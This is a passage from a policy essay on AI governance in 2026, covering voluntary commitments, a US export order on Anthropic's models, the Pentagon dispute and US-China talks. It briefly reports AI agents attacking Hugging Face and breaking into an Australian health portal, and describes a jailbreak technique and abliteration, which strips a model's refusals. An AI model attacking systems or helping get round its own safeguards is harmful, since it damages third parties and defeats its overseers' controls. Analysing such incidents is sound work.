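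The argument about rivals has some merit, since a lone pause may prevent little harm if rivals release equally dangerous models. But a company that pauses only when it has a large lead will rarely pause in a race as close as the one Amodei later described. The new condition removes the cases in which the old promise would have mattered most, when it was hardest to keep.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, argues that Anthropic had never irrevocably bound itself. The policy had always allowed for revision, and had specifically warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer admits it was easy to get a different impression. Commenters on the post argued about an earlier description of such commitments, which said companies would delay a model "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. One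 thought it would be odd to read this as having an unstated exception for when rivals were not delaying.

Other critics cared less about the wording than about whether Anthropic's promises could be trusted. People debated a remark under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that anybody who had ever believed in the policy would now feel betrayed. The defenders are probably right that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its mind. But the company had also gained from the impression that its commitment was firmer than that. Regulators, customers and prospective employees could reasonably have trusted Anthropic more than its competitors because of its public promise to pause, and few of them would have studied the revision clause.

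The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals continue development, but Anthropic could plausibly claim that it had not broken them. They let each company define its own thresholds and change its approach if it explained why in public, as Anthropic did. Anthropic could remove the central rule of its policy without the consent of the other signatories or of the British and South Korean governments, whereas in the Kimberley Process a single government can block a change.

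The revision may also affect other developers. Anthropic's original policy had entrepreneurial authority, in Green's sense, because others published similar frameworks, and they are equally free to follow its retreat. California's SB 53 makes this slightly harder by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely and to withdraw any they expect to break. The fine is also small for companies of this size.

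Anthropic's conditional offer of June 2026 answers its own objection better, because a company that will pause only if its rivals do loses nothing when they refuse. The Seoul signatories could have made their promises conditional on each other's, since they all accepted the same text on the same terms. Instead, each company promised separately to stop at a point it chose itself, and no one was responsible for telling the others whether it had stopped.

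## The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

In the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies accepted three more voluntary texts in less than ten weeks. President Trump signed the White House Accord with six of them on 29 September. President Macron got nine companies to sign the Paris Call on 9 November, and King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Like the Seoul commitments, all three depend on the companies' goodwill. But they came from different conveners and involve very different amounts of work, so the companies' choices among them give some idea of whether a company prefers the text its home government wants or the one that involves the least work.

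### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in September. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

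The vocabulary comes from company accounting, in which directors set up controls against error and fraud and an outside auditor checks them. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the accounting rules. AI safety auditors have few agreed standards to apply, whereas financial auditors apply published standards and the commission can punish companies that mislead their auditors.

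CNA (2026) reported that task force members met the companies on 3 December and set the first dates. SpaceX, which owns xAI, replaced xAI on the list.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), so that they do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways".
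- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

The controls look like a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Accord went from signature to dated tasks in nine weeks, which is quick. The dates also make it easier to check than most of the Seoul text, since anyone can ask each company in January who its auditor is.

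The tasks are fairly easy. A company can hire an auditor without giving it much access, and the auditor may have to start a month before there are standards to audit against. Anthropic, which already pays Accenture to evaluate it, may have little left to do. A company whose board committee doesn't meet in time hasn't broken a promise, because it promised only to aim for the date. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The administration has plenty of other ways to put pressure on an American developer, so the companies will probably try to meet the deadlines.

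### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace. About fifty people joined by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Macron had listed governments and companies together before, in the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity, which Microsoft had helped prepare.

Accounts of who signed the new Call differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy of the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each:

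- the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom;
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Dutch list includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which Stanciuc did not count, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which she counted. The Dutch list is the better source, because the Netherlands signed the declaration and published the names with the text. Stanciuc was probably working from an older list. Late signatures alone can't explain the differences, because her article appeared on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch page. Sakana may have changed its mind, or Dutch officials may have left it out by mistake.

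Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the American government knew what it was declining.

The Call cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, but only five of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul also signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the three Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments signed the Call. The four companies that signed only in Paris are useful to have, especially Hugging Face, which distributes other developers' models, but none is a frontier developer. Only two of the five leading American developers therefore signed a declaration about frontier models.

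Other groundwork includes the G7's Hiroshima process, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Neither the Dutch copy nor the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says who issued that last document or what they asked for.

In Paris the heads of government and the chief executives signed the same declaration, so the companies whose conduct it is meant to change also made promises in it. This solved one problem that the United Nations could not. Its Global Digital Compact could only "call on" developers, because they were not parties to it.

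Because governments and companies share one text, it is sometimes unclear who "we" refers to and who has to do what. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. A government can ensure compliance by inspecting companies, but a company can only comply. The phrase also does not specify which country's authorities are competent. If it means the home state's, American developers promised to obey American standards, which may be few. If it includes host states, OpenAI and Anthropic made a large concession by accepting oversight by France and Britain, though they are unlikely to have understood it that way.

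### What the developers promised in Paris

Developers committed to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Most earlier promises concerned models that a company was about to release, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The commitment does not cover copies of an open-weight model that somebody else runs, because those are outside the developer's control. It might also exclude a stolen model, or one that had copied itself to another company's computers, although a shutdown would be hardest and most urgent in those cases. The commitment also lets developers decide when to use the mechanism, so a company could keep its promise without ever shutting a model down.

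The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such limit. It also doesn't specify a deadline, format or audience, so a company could argue that the reports it already publishes with new models are enough. A company that tests less may know of fewer risks and so have less to disclose.

The evaluation clause has the most qualifiers. Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could cite its existing practice to justify continuing. Two months earlier, Amodei and Altman had both offered evaluators access similar to an employee's, so on this point their companies signed something weaker than they had already promised.

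A separate passage on evaluation might be more useful. All the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, though the publisher presumably decides which findings are sensitive. Global News suggests that these commitments would clarify the cryptic warnings companies issue about their own models. They would also help researchers like Stelling and colleagues, who had to compare safety frameworks with different terms and thresholds.

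The Call begins with a firm commitment to share information and give early warning of incidents, but the details are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made a firmer promise that whistleblowers will have secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

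The weakest wording is on open-weight models, the subject that divides the signatories most. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which alters the model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They add that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them, so a stricter clause might have led three of Macron's nine companies not to sign.

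The Call sets no deadlines, penalties or date for the signatories to review their progress. Stanciuc also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk, which governments at the Seoul summit had said they would try to develop.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles began the third effort in September, when he invited AI executives to Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the guests discussed whether they could jointly champion a set of principles. Ditchley, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then arranged confidential talks and published the result. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic,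 Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the principles.

The King had no power over these companies and did not claim any. Before the September meeting, a royal official said the King would not offer his own views but wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* reported that Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI credits the glamour of royalty and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. The King's role resembles what Abbott, Snidal and their co-authors call orchestration, since he lent his prestige to a private body that could work with the companies directly.

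Infobae lists all ten principles. They describe AI as an engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense. AI should serve people and the environment. Power brings responsibility and should not go unchecked, and humans must remain responsible when the stakes are highest. The same principles apply in the physical world as in the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. It should also expand opportunities for decent work and improve education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

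Hardly anyone would object to these ten headings, and a developer could agree with all of them without changing what it does. The text beneath them is more specific. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) quotes the statement that "technical power confers no right to govern". It also reports that humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and that merely signing off on the machine's answer is not enough. A hospital or a court could apply that rule, although it restricts the users of AI more than its developers.

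The passage on red lines matters most for frontier developers. It states that limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. This is nearly the opposite of the Seoul approach, in which each company sets its own thresholds. If the companies accept this position, they concede that they should not set the most important limits themselves, and they also do not have to set them for now, because no international agreement exists.

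It is unclear whether the companies accepted the principles. LaCasse calls them signatories, and the BBC reported that they had agreed to the principles. But none formally signed, according to Freedom Bunker, and royal sources treated their help with the drafting and their attendance at the palace as signs of support. If none signed, nobody can establish exactly what any one company promised. The principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, and Ditchley's aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains.

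Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind counted this as a strength. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the principles for a different reason. He told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep deciding alone what happens, and that governments should listen to the companies' warnings instead of offering them tax breaks and data centres.

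### Home government or weakest text?

The table shows which companies joined each text. A dash means that no official list or press report names the company as having joined.

| Company | Home state | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | United States | signed | signed | helped draft |
| Google, Nvidia | United States | signed | – | helped draft |
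| Meta, SpaceX (xAI) | United States | signed | – | – |
| Microsoft | United States | – | signed | helped draft |
| Amazon | United States | – | – | helped draft |
| Hugging Face | United States | – | signed | – |
| Cohere | Canada | – | signed | – |
| Mistral AI | France | – | signed | – |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | – | signed | – |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | – | signed | – |
| Domyn | Italy | – | signed | – |

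Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, which the United States declined to sign, as one would expect if companies follow their home governments. Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia also signed a text that their own governments had signed. Cohere had another reason to go along with its government, because Canada had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company.

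Four of the nine American companies signed in Paris without their government, and Black Forest Labs and Domyn signed although Germany and Italy did not. Washington's absence may have discouraged American companies, but they were clearly still free to sign.

If companies instead look for the weakest text, they would join the Dumfries House Principles and avoid the Accord, the only one of the three with dated tasks. Google and Nvidia partly fit this pattern, since they helped draft the principles and did not join the Paris Call, but they also signed the Accord. Meta and SpaceX do not fit it, because they joined only the Accord. In September the companies may have expected the Accord to be weaker than it became, because the task force did not set its dates until December. The Accord is also hard to rank against the Paris Call, because it requires companies to hire people and hold meetings, while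 the Call covers more of their conduct and gives foreign governments some say in it.

On balance, the companies' choices about what to sign depended more on whether their home government was behind the text than on how strong the text was. The White House obtained the signatures of all five leading American developers, and Macron obtained two. Google is the clearest example. Its main AI laboratory is in London, but it did not join the Paris Call even though the British government signed.

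The evidence is thin, though. Microsoft and Amazon may have been absent from the White House, and Meta from Dumfries House, because they weren't invited. OpenAI and Anthropic joined every initiative, so their choices don't show which ones they preferred, though they may have wanted to be seen joining. The table includes no Chinese developers.

### The cost of another declaration

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

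The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that such texts can do harm as well as achieve too little. His *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, which predates all three, compares declarations to money. If a central bank prints more money while the economy does not grow, each note buys less. Likewise, if governments and companies keep issuing urgent declarations without any more power to enforce them, each one does less to change what people expect or do. Researchers had counted 84 documents of AI ethics principles by 2019. The first declaration on a subject may set the agenda and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, a new one mainly shows that nobody has moved on to anything firmer.

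Floridi also worries that declarations reassure the public. People who believe somebody is protecting them may stop demanding real rules, which would leave them worse off than if there were no declaration. Many overlapping texts also let a powerful company choose the one that suits it, and give it a reason to keep them fragmented.

He doesn't object to all soft law, as lawyers call norms that are not binding. He calls it "iterative" if it is a step towards binding rules and "substitutive" if it takes their place, and gives four signs of the first kind:

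1. a date for reviewing or ending the text;
2. an explicit plan for a binding successor, with a timeline;
3. specific tasks for identifiable actors;
4. some duty to monitor or report.

A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though a text with all four can still fail if politicians lose interest.

The Dumfries House Principles do badly on this test because they address everyone in general and have no reporting requirement. The Paris Call does a little better, since it gives developers and governments separate duties and includes a promise to publish some test results, but it has neither a review date nor a plan for a treaty or law. The Accord does best, with named companies, dated tasks and an auditor. Oddly, the convener most hostile to regulation produced the text that looks most like a step towards it. But the second sign is what defines an iterative text, and Londono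 describes the Accord as leading towards self-regulation, so it may be a well-organised substitute for law.

There is some evidence against Floridi's pessimism. He accepts that he would be wrong if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, for example, now appear in European and Californian rules. The autumn's declarations also did not noticeably reassure anybody. In the weeks after the Paris Call, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for regulation, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, asked Congress for a law with a standalone AI regulator, LaCasse reported. They were probably reacting to the year's security breaches and not to the declarations, but demand for law should have been weaker by December if soft promises had been enough to reduce it.

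### Why start with soft promises

Soft law is usually defended on the grounds that legislators who act early may write the wrong rules and be unable to change them quickly. Floridi accepts this argument and has made it himself. It applies strongly to AI agents, since few people in early 2026 would have thought to require controls against a thousand agents organising an attack on a message board. European data protection law also grew out of decades of non-binding guidelines. But Floridi says this required a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a well-defined subject, which AI mostly lacks. The Hugging Face incident could be the triggering event.

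Non-binding promises are also the only kind that some governments can get. Sierra Leone and Bahrain have no frontier developers and small markets, so a developer could lose little by ignoring their laws. The Paris Call at least gives them a written promise from OpenAI and Anthropic, which they can quote back to the companies after an accident.

Londono calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but warns that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Of the three texts, the Accord is the best argument for starting with soft commitments, because the companies signed a general text in September and had accepted dates by December. They might have refused to sign if it had included dates from the start. The ozone negotiators also tightened their limits in steps, but their treaty was binding from the beginning, and DuPont had a commercial interest in making it stricter.

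The conveners of the other two texts also presented them as a start. The King said the Dumfries House Principles "are not, and could never be, the final word", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, attended the launch. Gulf News reported that he wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The United States and China, home to almost all the frontier developers, did not sign the Paris Call. Both belong to the G20, so the agreement could include them, but the G20 works by consensus and either country could block it.

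## Home-state power: the US order on Anthropic's models, and China

A company can promise foreign governments only what its own government allows. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, on 9 June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to break Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred all foreigners from using either model, and that evening Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The US government had already penalised Anthropic in March for refusing to allow two military uses of its models. China's government has similar power over its own developers. It controls what they may offer the public and has stopped at least one sale to a foreign buyer.

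### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos and limited who could use it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said it had to turn off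 both versions for everyone to be sure of complying. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. that evening.

Commerce cited national security but, according to Anthropic, its letter did not explain the danger. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a researcher at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and builds its own models. The researcher reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that might help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to the administration.

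Anthropic thought the finding was minor. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few simple, publicly known vulnerabilities that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, frontier developers could hardly release anything new. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

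Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, and outsiders know what the demonstration contained mostly from the company's own account. But citizenship was an odd basis for dealing with a jailbreak, because the order as written would have let an American criminal use the same technique. Commerce probably used export controls because no federal law allowed it to recall an unsafe model.

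The department relented in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, so the department was now judging the users as well as the model. The partners' foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. Reddie describes the partners as major American companies and government agencies, whereas DW mentions only a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, was therefore available to them while the public still could not use the more heavily protected version.

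On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed export licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Customers began to get Fable back on 1 July. Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean something else, and a customer in another country might reasonably have wondered what Lutnick meant.

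### Is using a model an export?

Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, lists the June order as an export ban. Yet foreigners could use Fable without its parameters leaving the United States. A customer in Paris, for example, could send a question to Anthropic's computers and receive an answer. As Reddie explains, export controls are based on the assumption that an item moves from one country to another, whereas here only access to the model crosses the border.

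American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If answering a question counts as sharing the technology, then Anthropic exports to India whenever Fable answers an Indian engineer in San Francisco. Commerce seems to have taken this view, since Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June explicitly lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports.

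Reddie thinks it is unsettled whether the law supports that reading. Congress gave Commerce broad powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department has indicated for about five years that these powers cover advanced AI. It has long controlled some software and encryption. But deemed-export rules were meant to protect knowledge of how to build a technology, and a customer who asks Fable to fix a program learns almost nothing about how to build Fable. Many developers also argue that, as long as the technology stays in the country, its users should bear the main duties.

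Open-weight models have so far escaped such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Keeping a model's parameters secret lets the developer monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model, but, as the June order showed, it also lets the home state cut off every foreign customer in an evening.

Commerce withdrew the order without resolving any of this, and could therefore issue another on the same basis. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An informal request avoids the legal question because a company that agrees has no order to challenge, and after June any American developer has a strong reason to agree. Informal requests also make it harder for foreign customers to tell how much of the decision was the company's own.

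### What the order meant abroad

Anthropic said the order had led to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built Fable into their software had to find a substitute, such as Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised clients to work out which staff were foreign nationals and whether any internal tools sent requests to a restricted model, in case the government restricted another one.

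The order limited how far foreign governments could rely on an American developer's promises. The wording Anthropic quoted made no exception for allies or safety testers. Britain's evaluators are foreign nationals, so on its face the order barred them from a model they had been testing a few weeks earlier. Developers had promised at Bletchley in 2023 to open their models to this sort of testing. Anthropic could not have kept such a promise for Fable between 12 and 30 June.

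A company's promise of restraint is usually harder for its home government to override than a promise of access, because the government can forbid the company to give foreigners a model or information about it. No American official made Anthropic begin training its next model in November when the company chose to wait until January, and it would be hard to find a law that allowed this. Foreign governments would therefore do well to ask developers for restraint where they can, and to get Washington's agreement as well when they need access. That agreement could be a standing exemption for allied evaluators in any future order.

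The home state can still punish restraint if the government is the customer.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

The US military was using Anthropic's models, but the company's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic refused to drop its limits. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, determined under two statutes that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. This allowed the department to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it.

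The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. It produced evidence that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would breach its terms. Anthropic denied that it was a risk. It argued that the law applied only if the company had acted with malice, and that the government had violated its rights to free speech and due process.

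Two courts reached opposite results on the same facts about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled first, against the designation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two rulings differed.

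| | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | yes | no, though the dissenting judge thought so |
| Why the department acted | to retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | designation struck down, permanent injunction | designation stands |

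The appeals court required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also found that the department had skipped a mandatory procedure before acting, but considered the error harmless.

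The government needed to win only one of the cases. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products when the department tells them to in writing, and the department had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its dealings with the company. Anthropic challenged the appeals ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November.

The department had a reasonable concern about reliability. A commander can't depend on software that may refuse an instruction, and many people who share Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons would still want elected officials to decide how an army fights. That concern supports buying from another supplier, but the designation also affected Anthropic's business with other companies. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warns that the government can now use a law traditionally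 aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

This matters for norms because terms of use are one of the few ways a developer can put a standard of conduct into effect by itself. If several developers had ruled out autonomous weapons, their terms might have become a shared norm without a treaty. After the appeals ruling, a developer that sets the same limit risks losing both the Pentagon and defence contractors as customers.

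The government and Anthropic maintained relations during their dispute. The government lifted its June controls while it was still fighting Anthropic in court, and the company signed the White House Accord with Trump four days after losing the appeal.

### How Beijing directs its developers

Chinese developers face more formal control than American ones before they release a product. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Practically every chatbot meets that condition. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

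A 2024 technical standard requires each company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including undermining "core socialist values", discrimination and copyright infringement. When testers check a sample of 1,000 questions by hand, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

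These thresholds are more precise than those in most of the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul, and a company can't lower them on its own. But they mostly concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, and hardly address whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. The registration rules also exempt research and services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore satisfy the regulator at home without making its model any safer for foreigners.

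Beijing also uses informal pressure, though the evidence for this comes mainly from unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was urgent. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to the Paris summit that February. Norms for companies have come largely from such summits, so a government that keeps its developers at home also reduces their role in writing those norms.

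China's government can also influence when a model is released. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, and the release was delayed. The officials wanted to make China less dependent on American chips, but if their encouragement can lead a developer to use worse hardware, it could presumably also lead one to run more safety tests.

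The best-documented intervention concerns a foreign takeover. At the end of 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI agent developed in China by founders who later moved the company to Singapore. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. By May Beijing had blocked the sale, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China could still block the sale after Manus had moved abroad, and it could presumably also act against a Chinese developer that moved to escape a safety rule.

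### When a home state strengthens a norm

The June order came close to the enforcement that voluntary commitments lack. The Commerce Department believed that a model had a security flaw, took it off the market within hours and allowed it back after the developer made further commitments. If the US government did the same to every model that failed a published test, American developers would face a stronger norm than any they have signed.

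The order fell short of that because it applied to one company and set no standard that others could follow. By Anthropic's account, GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the officials, but the order did not affect it. A rival that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have learned mainly to stay on good terms with the administration. The statute Anthropic asked for would have made the power more predictable and harder to misuse.

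A home state's help seems to depend on whom the norm restricts. Both governments readily keep powerful technology away from outsiders, as they did with Fable and Manus. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would work out a "protocol" to stop non-state actors from getting the most capable models. Both governments might therefore support a norm on securing models against theft, or on screening customers who ask for dangerous capabilities.

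A norm that restricts what the government itself may do with AI has much worse prospects, as Anthropic discovered at the Pentagon. So does one that might let the other country catch up. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The administration says "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.)

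Opposition of this kind does not stop companies from acting alone. American developers paused training and delayed models in the autumn of 2026 while their president was rejecting a general slowdown. However, they could not get his help in binding their competitors.

### The US–China dialogue

If the United States and China wanted the same rule, they could impose it on nearly every frontier developer. Before 2026, their main joint achievement on AI was a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. They began to talk seriously in 2026, and agreed to start a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing that May.

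Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round in the United States that September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that it took place alongside trade consultations. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet again by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

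A recent accident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, had shown why a channel might be useful. If an American agent did that to a Chinese hospital or power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to reassure the other. The channel's usefulness depends largely on details that the leaders left open, such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

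The channel also depends on the companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major developers to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident had to be before one told the other. Both countries already have some reporting rules. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, though to a state agency, and China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But a hotline between presidents would not have helped in the first nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, because OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

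So the dialogue could produce an obligation for developers even if neither government intends to regulate them. A duty to report incidents would suit both home states because it would give each one information about its own companies, and it would be easier to accept than a limit on what those companies may build. Triolo thinks the arrangement will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Developers would share that concern, since their government might pass their reports to a foreign rival's government.

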